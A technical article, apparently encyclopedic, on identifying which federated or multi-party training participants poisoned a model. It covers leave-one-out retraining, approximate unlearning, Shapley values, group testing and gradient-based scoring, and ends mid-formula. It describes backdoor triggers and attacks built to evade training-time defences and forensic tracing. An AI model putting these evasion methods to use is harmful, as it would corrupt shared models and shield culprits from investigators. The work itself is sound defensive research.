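# Identifying Malicious Clients After the Fact in Federated and Multi-Party Training

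## How several parties train one model, and what an investigator starts from

Identifying malicious clients after the fact means working out which participant corrupted a jointly trained model after the model is in use. Hospitals, banks or phones train one model together because none of them has enough data alone, or because privacy law forbids them to share it. If one of them, or an intruder on its systems, adds bad training data, the model may later give a wrong answer that looks deliberate. An investigator then has to find the participant responsible, and someone has to repair the model.

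Researchers call this work poisoning forensics, or traceback. The earliest methods, from around 2022, were built for training data stored in one place and traced the fault to individual examples. When the data belong to many parties, it is more useful to identify which party is responsible. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) presented what they describe as the first such method for models that clients train on their own machines. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) addressed the case where all the data go into one encrypted training run. In both settings, a contributor is any party whose data shape the shared model.

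### One round of federated learning

In federated learning the contributors, whom the literature calls clients, keep their data and train in rounds under the coordination of a server. At the start of round *t* the server sends the current model to all the clients or to a sample of them. The model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written $w_t$. Client *i* goes on training it with its own data and arrives at its own version, $w_t^{(i)}$. It sends back only the difference, the model update $g_t^{(i)} = w_t^{(i)} - w_t$. The server combines the updates and moves the shared model:

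$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_t \cdot \mathrm{Agg}(g_t^{(1)}, g_t^{(2)}, \dots, g_t^{(n)})$$

The learning rate $\alpha_t$ sets how far the model moves in one round, and Agg is the aggregation rule. The usual rule, FedAvg, averages the clients' updates, so one client can change the result a lot. Suppose the model has a single parameter with the value 2.0, the learning rate is 1, and three clients send +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. The average is +0.1, so the parameter rises to 2.1. If the last client sends −1.0 instead, the average is −0.2 and the parameter falls to 1.8.

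The server receives each client's update separately, along with some bookkeeping about who took part, but it does not receive the data (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026, *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*). An investigator who has kept the updates therefore has a separate record for every client. These records can be large. In their main experiment, Jia and colleagues ran 1,500 rounds with 100 clients, which makes 150,000 updates. Some federated systems deliberately give up these records by using secure aggregation, a cryptographic step after which the server learns only the sum of the updates. Methods that compare individual clients' updates cannot be used on those systems.

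### Pooled private training

Pooled private training puts everyone's examples into a single training run without showing them to anyone. The contributors, here called data owners, can do this with secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several servers compute jointly on data that none of them can read. Each owner splits every number into random-looking shares. To share the value 7 among three servers, an owner might send 52 to one, −31 to another and −14 to the last. The shares add up to 7, and no two servers can work out the value from their shares. Real protocols do this arithmetic modulo a large number. The servers can add and multiply shared values by exchanging messages, and they can build the rest of training from those two operations.

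The other option is protected hardware. The owners encrypt their data for a sealed region of a processor, which decrypts the data and trains the model on it. The machine's operator cannot read that region's memory.

Neither route checks that the data are trustworthy. MPC can force a data owner to follow the protocol, but that owner can still feed in mislabelled images. The privacy that protects everyone else's records also hinders the usual remedy, which is to inspect the training data and remove what seems wrong.

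In pooled training, clients don't compute updates, so an investigator has none to examine. The investigator starts from a pool of unreadable examples, but the system still records which owner supplied each one. The servers can compute a quantity over all of one owner's examples and reveal a single number for that owner. Rose and colleagues want results only for whole owners, because scores for single examples could let an outsider work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set.

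### Targeted poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training. An untargeted attack makes the model worse overall, and people notice. A targeted attack makes the model give an answer the attacker chose (the target label) on inputs the attacker chose (the target inputs), without changing its accuracy on other inputs.

Suppose ten hospitals train a shared classifier to sort chest X-rays into "nodule" and "clear". An attacker at one hospital copies some scans that show nodules, adds a small white square to a corner of each copy and relabels the copies "clear". The trained model classifies ordinary scans as well as it would have without the attack, but it labels any scan with the white square "clear", even if the scan shows a nodule. This attack is a backdoor. The white square is its trigger, and any input that carries the trigger is a target input. Other attacks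 need no trigger. In one test by Jia and colleagues, the malicious clients added photographs of unripe bananas labelled "cucumber" to the training data, and the target inputs were other photographs of unripe bananas.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target inputs to which the model gives the target label. If the hospitals add the square to 200 scans that show nodules and the model labels 130 of them "clear", the ASR is 65%. Subramanian and colleagues point out that the count must exclude scans that really are clear, because the model would label them "clear" without any attack.

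In federated learning an attacker can also tamper with the update. The Scaling attack trains on trigger-carrying copies like those above and multiplies the update by a factor before sending it. ALIE (short for "a little is enough") uses the same poisoned copies but computes the update by solving an optimisation problem. In pooled private training a contributor sends no update, so it can corrupt only its data.

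Contributors' data also differ for innocent reasons. A cancer centre has many scans with nodules and a screening clinic has few. Such data are called non-IID because the contributors' examples come from different distributions. The clinic's updates push the model towards "clear" on nearly everything, which is part of what an attacker's updates do. Experimenters create this skew artificially. Jia and colleagues split 100 clients into ten groups, one for each label, and sent each training example to its own label's group with probability 0.5 and to each of the other groups with probability about 0.06. A probability of 0.1 for every group would have made the data IID. Many other studies draw each client's mix of labels from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α sets the skew. At α = 100 the mixes are almost identical, and at α = 0.1 most clients' examples are concentrated in a few labels.

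### Catching an attacker during training, and naming one afterwards

A defence that runs during training has to check updates round by round without the trigger, the target label or any example of the harm, so it looks for contributors who behave oddly.

Identification after deployment starts from a wrong answer by the model. For example, a radiologist notices that the model called an obvious nodule "clear", or an automatic check flags the scan. The investigator takes that input and its wrong label, the list of contributors, and whatever record the trainers kept. In federated learning, the record holds the shared model and the clients' updates from selected rounds, called check points. In the pooled setting of Rose and colleagues, it holds stored intermediate models and compressed gradients, which measure how each example was pushing the parameters at that point in training. The record has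 to be enough without the contributors' help, because by then some may have left or may have had to delete their data by law. Most of these methods cannot start without a record. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), which studies poisoned code-completion models, notes that the federated methods typically assume stored gradient information, which is not kept for those models.

The wrong answer must also result from an attack, because models make ordinary mistakes that no contributor caused on purpose. Jia and colleagues adapted their method to tell attacks from such mistakes and tested it on 50 target inputs and 50 ordinary errors. It classified 96% of the target inputs and 98% of the errors correctly.

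An investigation can end in a ranking of the contributors by influence score, which estimates how much each one pushed the model towards the wrong answer. It can also end in an accusation against every contributor whose score is above a threshold. Rose and colleagues note that a false accusation can have legal consequences for an innocent data owner. Even a correct accusation identifies only the party whose data or updates carried the poison. That party may have been the victim of an intruder, and the training record can't establish whether it was.

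### Measuring an accusation and a ranking

Four measures describe how accurately a method accuses contributors. Detection accuracy (DACC) is the share of all contributors that the method classifies correctly. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent contributors that it accuses, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of malicious ones that it misses. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious ones that it catches, so TPR = 1 − FNR. Detection accuracy is misleading when malicious contributors are rare. If 20 of 100 contributors are malicious, a method that never accuses anyone scores 80%.

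Lowering the threshold raises both the TPR and the FPR, so a TPR means little without the FPR. Rose and colleagues fix the FPR at 0.1%. They train models on clean data, score the contributors for ordinary errors, and set the threshold so that only 0.1% of these harmless cases would lead to an accusation. With ten hospitals and one culprit, wrongly accusing one of the nine innocent hospitals gives an FPR of 11%, so an FPR of 0.1% is only meaningful over many repeated trials. At that rate, at most about one investigation in 110 would wrongly accuse a hospital.

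Two other measures apply to rankings. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the highest-placed culprit, so it is 1 if a culprit comes first and 0.5 if the best-placed one comes second. Average precision takes every culprit into account. For each culprit, one computes the share of culprits among the contributors ranked at or above that position, then averages these shares. With two culprits in first and fourth place, the shares are 1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75, although the reciprocal rank is 1. Averaging each measure over many trials gives the mean reciprocal rank (mRR) and the mean average precision (mAP).

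A method can rank the clients perfectly and still accuse no one. Suppose hospital G poisoned the X-ray model and scores 2.6, the other nine hospitals score between −1.2 and 1.9, and the threshold set from clean models is 3.0. G ranks first, so the reciprocal rank and the average precision are both 1. No hospital passes the threshold, so the TPR is 0% and the FNR is 100%. Detection accuracy is still 90% because the method correctly accuses none of the other nine hospitals.

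This happens in real experiments too. Rose and colleagues tested their method on Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly alters training images but leaves their labels correct. With four malicious owners among ten, the method ranked a malicious owner first in every trial (mRR 1.0) but never accused any of them at the 0.1% setting. With a single malicious owner, it ranked that owner first in every trial and accused it in half of them. Such a ranking is good enough to tell an investigator whom to look at first, but it is a poor basis for expelling anyone.

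### What training-time defences let through

Investigation after training matters because defences during training can fail. Jia and colleagues tested several, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious and attacking in every round. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they ran FLDetector, which flags clients whose updates are inconsistent from one round to the next. Under the Scaling attack, its detection accuracy was 40%. It flagged 43 of the 80 honest clients and missed 17 of the 20 malicious ones, so flagging nobody would have been twice as accurate. Under ALIE, its accuracy was 0%, because it flagged every honest client and missed every malicious one. This was partly because Jia and colleagues set the scaling factor to 1 in these runs. The malicious clients therefore trained exactly as the rules prescribe, only on bad data, and nothing in that process would make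 their updates inconsistent. FLDetector did well in some other tests, with 96% accuracy against the Scaling attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

The other family of defences changes the aggregation rule. Trim drops the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging, and Median takes the middle value. FLTrust compares the updates with one the server computes from its own small clean dataset. FLAME clusters the updates by direction, shrinks the large ones and adds noise. The ASR of the Scaling attack under each rule was as follows.

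| Dataset | FedAvg (no defence) | Trim | Median | FLTrust | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 68% | 95% | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 95% | 89% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| MNIST (digits) | 95% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| ImageNet-Fruits (photographs) | 88% | 75% | 84% | 11% | 10% |

On CIFAR-10, FLAME barely helped, and the attack was more successful under Trim and Median than with no defence. Jia and colleagues attribute the failures to non-IID data, which make honest updates so varied that malicious ones no longer stand out. The kind of task must matter too, because the digits data were equally skewed and every rule worked there against the same attack. The result also depends on the attack, since one that uses rare images without a trigger kept an ASR of 96% or more on the same digits under Trim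 and Median. Jia and colleagues were proposing a forensic method, and they ran these tests with a fifth of the clients malicious, which is a lot. Still, the tests show that a model can be poisoned despite a respectable defence. Ordinary accuracy would not reveal the poisoning either, since under FedAvg the Scaling attack lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Defences have improved since then but still fail against some attacks. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven defences against an attacker who reads every honest update before sending its own, and each one failed with between one and four malicious clients out of 20. Few real attackers would know that much, and the best combined defences the team built withstood the same attacker. Subramanian and colleagues found that six recent attacks had an ASR of 85% to 100% against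 older defences and 1% to 3% against their own. However, their defence also rejected 4% to 24% of honest updates, and these mistakes were concentrated on a few clients, with five honest clients having 69% of their updates rejected. An investigator who treated a history of rejected updates as evidence of guilt would suspect those five first.

Results from other settings are more mixed. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning without a central server, found that the two most consistent defences still left an average attack success rate of about 34%. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) studied network intrusion detection with ten clients and up to two attackers, and found that fixed defences helped only against small triggers. *FedGraph* (2026) tested its own defence on federated fine-tuning of language models and caught about 92% of malicious clients when the data were evenly spread,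 but 85% when they were most skewed.

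## Retraining without each party in turn

The most direct way to learn whether a party caused a wrong answer is to retrain the model without that party, which is called leave-one-party-out retraining. If the ten hospitals' model calls an obvious nodule "clear", the investigator trains ten more models, each leaving out a different hospital, and tests them on the same scan. The nine trained with the guilty hospital's data should repeat the mistake. The one trained without it should get the scan right, because nothing in its training data links a white square to the label "clear".

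The investigator can also score each party by how far the model moves when that party is absent. Write $D$ for all the data, $D_i$ for party *i*'s data, and $A(D, r)$ for the model that training produces from $D$ with random choices $r$. The loss $\ell$ is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that a model gives to the wrong label $\hat y$ on the target input $x$. The influence score of party *i* is then

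$$I_i = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\ell(A(D \setminus D_i, r); x, \hat y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_r\big[\ell(A(D, r); x, \hat y)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_r$ means the average over the random choices. If the deployed model gives "clear" a probability of 0.97, its loss is 0.03. If the probability falls to 0.05 without hospital G, the loss rises to 3.00 and G's score is about 3. Without an innocent hospital the probability might go from 0.97 to 0.96, which gives a score of 0.01.

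This test directly measures the suspect's effect, since it compares the deployed model with the one the parties would have had without the suspect. The investigator doesn't have to know how the attack works or to have stored any model updates, so the test works even under secure aggregation. The difficulties are random variation between training runs, missing data, the compute required and, worst of all, accomplices.

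### Chance differences between training runs

Two training runs on identical data produce different models because training starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order. In federated learning, the server often also samples clients at random for each round. The models agree on easy inputs but may disagree on hard ones. Reusing the same random numbers doesn't solve this, because leaving out a party changes which examples are grouped in each step, and the runs diverge from there.

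Suppose the X-ray scan is a borderline case, and one run in five would classify it correctly by luck even with all ten hospitals taking part. If we retrain only once without each hospital, each of the nine innocent hospitals has a 20% chance of looking guilty. The chance that at least one of them does is $1 - 0.8^9$, or 87%.

The remedy is to repeat each run with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices. Suppose the investigator trains five models without each hospital and accuses a hospital only if the mistake disappears in at least four of them. Each innocent hospital then has a 0.7% chance of being accused, and the chance that at least one of the nine is accused is about 6%. If leaving out the culprit removes the mistake in 95% of runs, the investigator still identifies the culprit 98% of the time. This takes 50 training runs, plus five more to measure how often the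 mistake appears when every hospital is included.

A strong backdoor, which works in nearly every run, needs fewer seeds than an attack aimed at a single image. Rose and colleagues say single-image attacks are hard to trace partly because their success varies.

### Getting the same data back

Retraining needs the original data, and the parties may no longer have it or may not hand over the same version. In federated learning, the clients must also repeat the training. Leaving out each of the 100 clients in Jia and colleagues' main experiment once would take 150,000 rounds, even with a single seed. The attacker would take part in 99 of the 100 runs. If the attacker trained on clean data throughout, the mistake would vanish whichever client the investigator left out, and every client would look guilty. The control run with all clients would show that some client had changed its behavior, but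 not which one.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes Arc, a system for auditing models after deployment when they were trained privately on pooled data. Before training, each data owner issues a cryptographic commitment, a short code that binds the owner to its data without revealing the data. When an audit starts, the owners enter their data again, and the servers check it against the commitments to detect swapped data.

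The check treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial. For the three values 3, 5 and 2, the polynomial is $3B + 5B^2 + 2B^3$. The servers pick a random point and use the shares they hold to evaluate the polynomial there. At $B = 10$ the result is 2,530. If the owner had changed the 5 to a 4, the result would be 2,430. The owner then has to prove that the polynomial it committed to before training has the same value at that point. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points, and the protocol picks the point from a very large range of numbers, so a changed dataset almost certainly fails. The owner also adds a random mask so that the value reveals nothing about the data. If the check fails, Arc stops and identifies the owner whose input didn't match.

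In Arc's own evaluation, this check was up to 10,000 times faster than earlier approaches, and its commitments were up to a million times smaller. It can't be run if an owner has deleted its data, because Arc needs the data a second time.

### Approximate unlearning and Camel

Approximate unlearning takes less computation and starts from the finished model. The servers adjust that model for a few epochs (passes through the data) until it behaves roughly as if one party's data had been absent. In the version Rose and colleagues analyse, everyone else's examples keep their labels, while the suspect's examples get an equal share of every possible label, so the model learns to favour no label for them. The investigator repeats this for each party, starting from the same deployed model, and checks whether the wrong answer goes away.

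In *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*, Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues (2022) proposed Camel, a system that performs audits of this kind on models trained under MPC to trace a fault to the party responsible. Arc uses the same unlearning approach to attribute a prediction to a party, and its designers found that a few epochs are enough for the differences to show.

Rose and colleagues used 30 epochs for training on CIFAR-10 and 5 for unlearning. Ten full retrainings, each on nine-tenths of the data, would take the equivalent of 270 passes over the whole dataset, compared with 50 for ten unlearnings.

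Under MPC even that is slow. On CIFAR-10, Camel's preparation took 696 hours (29 days) with semi-honest servers, which follow the protocol but may try to learn what they can from the messages they see. With malicious servers, which may break the protocol, extra safeguards raised this to 2,734 hours, almost four months. The servers were ordinary cloud machines on one fast local network. Rose and colleagues, whose own method roughly halves these times, compare Camel's preparation to a full training run. Lycklama and Hithnawi, who helped build Camel, also worked on this comparison, so it is probably fair to Camel.

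The servers do most of that work only once. After they have prepared one adjusted model per owner, an investigation needs only a single prediction from each model. With malicious servers, these predictions took 27 seconds on the local network and 73 minutes on a simulated long-distance connection. The servers can also prepare the models right after training, before anyone has complained, and keep them. The owners can then delete their data.

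### When two parties hold the same poison

Leaving out one party at a time fails if another party's poison is enough to keep the backdoor in the model. Rose and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in Theorem A.2.

Suppose hospitals G and H hold the same poisoned dataset and the other eight hold the same clean one. Let $\Theta_c$ be the set of parameter settings that do as well as possible on the clean data, and $\Theta_p$ the set that do as well as possible on the poisoned data. Clean scans have no white square, so $\Theta_c$ includes models with and without the backdoor. Assume the two sets overlap, so one model can fit both datasets at the same time.

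Training on the pool means minimising a weighted average of the two losses,

$$L(\theta) = \alpha L_c(\theta) + (1 - \alpha) L_p(\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the pool that is clean. Neither loss can go below its own minimum. A setting in both sets reaches both minima at once, so no setting can do better on the average. A setting that misses either minimum does worse. The best settings for the pool are therefore exactly those in both $\Theta_c$ and $\Theta_p$, and this holds for every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1.

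Leaving out one hospital changes only $\alpha$, which is 8/10 with all ten hospitals, 8/9 without G, and 7/9 without one of the innocent hospitals. The best settings are the same in all three cases, so all ten retrained models keep the backdoor and the investigator has no reason to suspect anyone. $\alpha$ becomes 1 only when the investigator leaves out both G and H, and then training can again end in a model without the backdoor.

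The theorem assumes, among other things, that the clean and poisoned data are compatible and that the model is large enough to learn both. Backdoor data is usually compatible with clean data because the trigger doesn't occur in clean data, but poison that contradicts clean examples is not. Suppose 60 clean scans of some rare type are labelled "nodule", and G and H each add 40 scans of the same type labelled "clear". With 80 "clear" labels against 60 "nodule" labels, the model learns "clear". Without either G or H, there are only 40 "clear" labels against 60, so the model learns "nodule" and the mistake is corrected. Leaving out an innocent hospital with 10 of the clean scans gives 80 against 50, and the mistake remains, so the test works in this case even with two culprits.

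The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible parameters. Real training stops after a fixed number of epochs and may learn a backdoor less well from half as much poison. This helps less when the attack used much more poison than it needed. Rose and colleagues point out that stealthy attacks can succeed with less than 1% of the training set, so an attacker who spreads several times that amount across two parties can lose one of them and still succeed.

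### Why approximate unlearning partly escapes

More faithful retraining can't solve this problem, because the theorem already assumes perfect retraining. Approximate unlearning does better here because it keeps the suspect's examples in the pool and changes their labels, instead of removing them as retraining would. The suspect's copies of the poison then work against the copies its accomplices hold.

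For a backdoor whose trigger never appears in clean data, Rose and colleagues' analysis gives a simple formula. Let $p$ be the probability that the poisoned model gives to the attacker's label on the target input, $C$ the number of classes, and $f$ the share of all the poison that the unlearned party holds. After unlearning, the probability is

$$p' = p + f\left(\frac{1}{C} - p\right)$$

With ten classes, two equally guilty owners and $p = 0.99$, unlearning either culprit lowers the probability of the wrong answer to about 0.55. With four culprits it falls to about 0.77. The model still gives the wrong answer in both cases, so an investigator who checked only the answer would learn nothing. But the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.61 with two culprits and to 0.26 with four, while unlearning an innocent owner leaves it at 0.01. A score computed from the loss can therefore identify all the culprits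 where exact retraining would find none.

The experiments support this. With an ordinary backdoor on CIFAR-10 and up to four malicious owners among ten, unlearning ranked every malicious owner above every innocent one.

### Attacks designed to defeat unlearning

The same formula shows that unlearning is weak when the model was never confident in the wrong answer, because unlearning works by reducing that confidence. If $p$ is 0.20 and there are two culprits, unlearning one of them lowers $p$ only to 0.15 and raises the loss from 1.6 to 1.9. Rose and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, in which the poisoned data has inconsistent labels.

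Another attack is designed to weaken when the model gets worse at classifying normal inputs. When the investigator unlearns an innocent owner, the model's general accuracy falls and the attack weakens, so that owner looks responsible. Rose and colleagues tested this attack alone and combined with inconsistent labels.

The table gives results for unlearning on CIFAR-10 with ten owners. The random-order column gives the mean average precision of a randomly shuffled list of the ten owners. The TPR and FPR use a threshold meant to keep the FPR at 0.1%.

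| Attack | Malicious owners | mAP | mAP in random order | mRR | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent labels | 1 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 22.1% | 0.02% |
| | 2 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 5.6% | 0.04% |
| | 3 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 1.6% | 0% |
| | 4 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0% | 0% |
| Tied to ordinary accuracy | 1 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 78.9% | 0.11% |
| | 2 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 58.4% | 0.05% |
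| | 3 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 38.2% | 0% |
| | 4 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 18.7% | 0% |
| Both combined | 1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| | 2 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| | 3 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 1.6% | 0% |
| | 4 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.2% | 0% |

Against the combined attack, unlearning ranked owners hardly better than chance, however many were malicious. Its mAP rose with the number of culprits, but so did that of a random ranking, which is more likely to place a culprit near the top when there are more of them. With inconsistent labels alone, the ranking still helped find a single culprit but was almost no help with four. The attack tied to accuracy did less harm and left most of the ranking intact, so an investigator could still use it to decide whom to examine first, but accusations became rare as the number of culprits grew.

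These attacks rest on the strong assumption that the attackers know how the tracing method works and can design their poison around it. This probably also makes the attacks less reliable, because a model that only slightly prefers the wrong answer is likely to give the right one on some target inputs. Still, both of Camel's weaknesses come from treating the rise in loss after a mild adjustment as evidence of guilt, so they aren't specific to its code. Rose and colleagues' gradient-based method kept its mAP above 0.99 against all three attacks.

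### Leaving out groups of parties

If removing one culprit can have little effect because others remain, the investigator can also retrain without groups of parties. With ten parties there are 10 single parties, 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 210 groups of four, so testing every group of up to four takes 385 training runs. Four is a natural limit because methods of this kind usually assume that fewer than half of the parties are malicious.

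In the idealised case with G and H as culprits, the mistake would disappear in 37 of the 385 runs. One of these leaves out only G and H, and the other 36 also leave out one or two innocent hospitals. The investigator should therefore start with the smallest groups and stop at the first size where the mistake disappears.

Testing more groups leads to more false accusations by chance. In the earlier example, an innocent party passed the four-out-of-five rule by luck 0.7% of the time. At that rate, two or three of the groups that don't contain both culprits would also pass. Requiring the mistake to disappear in all five runs lowers the expected number to about 0.1. Removing a larger group can also change the model's answer because less data remains. A model trained without four of ten hospitals has lost about 40% of its data.

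If one run takes 15 minutes, 385 runs take four days on one machine, or 20 days with five seeds. If one run takes a week, they take more than seven years. Under MPC, even unlearning is too slow. Camel's 696 hours for ten owners come to about 70 hours per owner, so adjusting the model for all 385 groups would take about three years with semi-honest servers and about twelve with malicious ones.

The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of parties. Twenty parties can form 6,195 groups of up to four, and 100 parties can form more than four million. Exhaustive testing therefore suits a consortium of ten banks much better than a network of phones.

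### Shapley values

Leaving out one party from the full set is only one of the comparisons an investigator can make. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a party's effect over every possible set of other parties. For $n$ parties it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all parties, and $v(S)$ is 1 if the model trained on the parties in $S$ gives the wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The weights correspond to the parties joining one by one in random order. If the investigator trains a new model after each arrival, and the wrong answer persists once it appears, a party's Shapley value is the probability that the wrong answer first appears when that party joins.

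This solves the problem of accomplices in the idealised case. When both G and H hold the poison, the wrong answer appears as soon as either joins. Each joins before the other in half of all orders, so each gets a value of 0.5 and everyone else gets 0. With four culprits, each gets 0.25. Leaving out one party at a time, by contrast, gives all ten hospitals a score of 0.

The exact calculation needs a model for every subset of parties, which is 1,024 models for ten parties and more than a million for twenty. An investigator can estimate the values from a random sample of joining orders, though the estimates are noisier. Many of the models would also be trained by only two or three parties, and such weak models make mistakes unrelated to poisoning.

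Arc avoids retraining by replacing the neural network with a simpler classifier, which labels an input according to the nearest training examples in the network's internal representation. The Shapley values for such a classifier have a direct formula that MPC can evaluate efficiently. Arc uses this formula to score single examples, but it scores whole parties by unlearning, which reveals less about the data.

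### Testing overlapping groups

In the idealised case, a model trained on any group of parties has the backdoor exactly when the group includes a culprit. The investigator can therefore train models on different groups and test each model for the backdoor, just as a laboratory can pool blood samples from several people and test each pool for an infection. If the groups overlap, the pattern of positive and negative results can identify the culprits.

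*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea during federated training. Under secure aggregation, the server sees one sum per group and tests it for signs of poisoning. In a small example with five clients, the first group contains clients 1, 2 and 4, and the second contains clients 2, 3 and 5. If only the first group tests positive, the second group's result clears client 2, leaving clients 1 and 4 as suspects. If both groups test positive, the cause could be client 2 alone or, for example, clients 1 and 3 together. Real tests also make errors, so FedGT chooses its groups using error-correcting codes, which can recover a message even if part of it is garbled. The server then removes the identified clients and trains with the rest.

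Grouping clients reduces privacy somewhat, but the design limits the loss. Even by combining the two sums in the example, the server cannot isolate the total of fewer than three clients, so clients have the same privacy as in secure aggregation among three.

FedGT targets collaborations of up to about 50 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, where the attacker has poisoned training data before training starts. One of its two versions raises fewer false alarms but misses more malicious clients than the other. Xhemrishi and colleagues divide the numbers of missed clients and false alarms by the total number of clients, so their error measures differ from the FNR and FPR. If 3 of 15 clients are malicious and the server misses all three, the FNR is 100% but their misdetection figure is 20%.

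To use such groups after deployment, an investigator would need two things that training-time testing does not require. One is either the group sums from earlier rounds or enough data to train one model per group. The other is a test built on the target input, such as whether a group's model gives it the attacker's label. This test would be much more precise than a search for generally odd updates, because the investigator now knows what the attack does.

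The saving would be small for a small consortium. If at most two of ten parties are malicious, there are 56 possible answers, including that none are. Distinguishing among them takes at least six yes-or-no tests, compared with ten if a separate model is trained on each party's data. With 100 parties and the same limit of two, the minimum is 13 tests instead of 100, although practical designs need more than the minimum, and still more if the tests can give wrong results.

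### Keeping one model per party

Testing each party alone takes almost no extra computation if the parties design their system for it from the start. In an ensemble such as SafeNet, which Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea proposed for private collaborative training in 2023, every data owner trains its own model and the combined system answers by majority vote. Rose and colleagues count ensembles among the measures that stop some but not all poisoning attacks.

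Leaving out a party then only means recounting the votes without it. Suppose the hospitals had built such a system and three of them are malicious. The three malicious models and three honest ones that made an ordinary mistake call the scan "clear", which makes six votes out of ten. Leaving out any one hospital doesn't change the result, because "clear" still wins by at least 5 to 4. Leaving out all three malicious hospitals changes the result to "nodule", by 4 to 3. A computer can do all 385 recounts in a moment, or calculate the exact Shapley values, without training anything.

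The individual votes are also useful evidence, but it takes more than one scan to separate the three malicious models from the three mistaken ones. Across more target inputs, the malicious models will make the same mistake nearly every time and the honest ones will not. Three poisoned models out of ten can't win a vote on their own, so the attack succeeds only on scans that several honest models also get wrong.

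The ensemble loses accuracy because each model learns from only one party's data. A screening clinic with very few nodules would train a poor nodule detector, which would cast many of the mistaken votes that make an investigation harder. Prediction also takes more computation. Rose and colleagues measured 0.83 seconds for one private CIFAR-10 prediction with semi-honest servers and 2.25 seconds with malicious ones, and an ensemble of ten would need ten such predictions for every input.

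## Scoring each client from its stored model updates

If the server kept the clients' updates, an investigator can estimate each client's part in a wrong answer without training another model. Jia and colleagues published a method for this, FLForensics, at NeurIPS 2025. During training, the server stores the shared model and the clients' updates at regular checkpoints. When someone finds a misclassified target input, the server works out how far each stored update pushed the model towards that wrong answer and adds up the results for each client. It then groups the clients by their totals and accuses the clients in some of the groups.

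### From one wrong answer to a score for every client

The calculation uses the same loss as leave-one-party-out retraining, written $\ell(x, y; w)$, where $x$ is the target input, $y$ is the target label and $w$ is the model's parameters. Before training, a ten-class model gives every label a probability of about 0.1, so the loss is about 2.3. Once the model confidently predicts the wrong label $y$, the loss is close to zero. The aim is to identify which clients caused this drop.

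The gradient $\nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)$ lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter of the round-*t* model rose. Multiplying each entry by the change in its parameter and adding up the products gives roughly the change in the loss, as long as the step is small. Adding this up over all $R$ rounds gives the whole fall:

$$\ell(x, y; w_0) - \ell(x, y; w_R) \approx -\sum_{t} \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^\top (w_{t+1} - w_t)$$

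Each step $w_{t+1} - w_t$ mixes the updates of many clients. To isolate client *i*, Jia and colleagues replace the real step with the one the server would have taken if it had used only that client's update, $\alpha_t g_t^{(i)}$. The client's influence score is then

$$s_i = -\sum_{t \in \Omega,\ i \in C_t} \alpha_t \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^\top g_t^{(i)}$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of check points and $C_t$ is the set of clients that took part in round *t*. A positive score means that the client's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

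Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient at some checkpoint is (−2, 1) and the learning rate is 1. Hospital G sends the update (0.3, 0.1). Multiplying the gradient and the update entry by entry and summing gives −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5, so this round adds 0.5 to G's score. Another hospital sends (−0.1, 0.2). Its sum is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so its score falls by 0.4.

In the experiments, Jia and colleagues first rescale every update to length 1, so that differences in size don't distort the scores. If G multiplied its update by ten, its score for that round would not change. But a tiny update in the wrong direction also counts as much as a large one.

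The gradient is usually small once the model is confident in the wrong answer, because the loss is then close to zero. The rounds in which the model was still learning the backdoor therefore contribute most to the scores, and a server that kept only the last few rounds would have little evidence. A client also gets the full score for an update even if the aggregation rule discarded most of it. This probably helps an investigator, who wants to know who tried to poison the model.

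### Honest clients with many examples of the target label

The honest screening clinic also has a high score $s$, because its updates push the model towards "clear" on nearly everything. This happens partly because the last layer of a classifier usually adds a constant, called a bias, to each label's score, whatever the image shows. Training on a "clear" scan raises the bias for "clear", which also affects the target scan with the white square. Jia and colleagues found that $s$ alone does not separate such label-rich honest clients from malicious ones.

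Their solution is to score every client a second time on a non-target input $x'$, which has nothing to do with the attack:

$$s'_i = -\sum_{t \in \Omega,\ i \in C_t} \alpha_t \nabla \ell(x', y; w_t)^\top g_t^{(i)}$$

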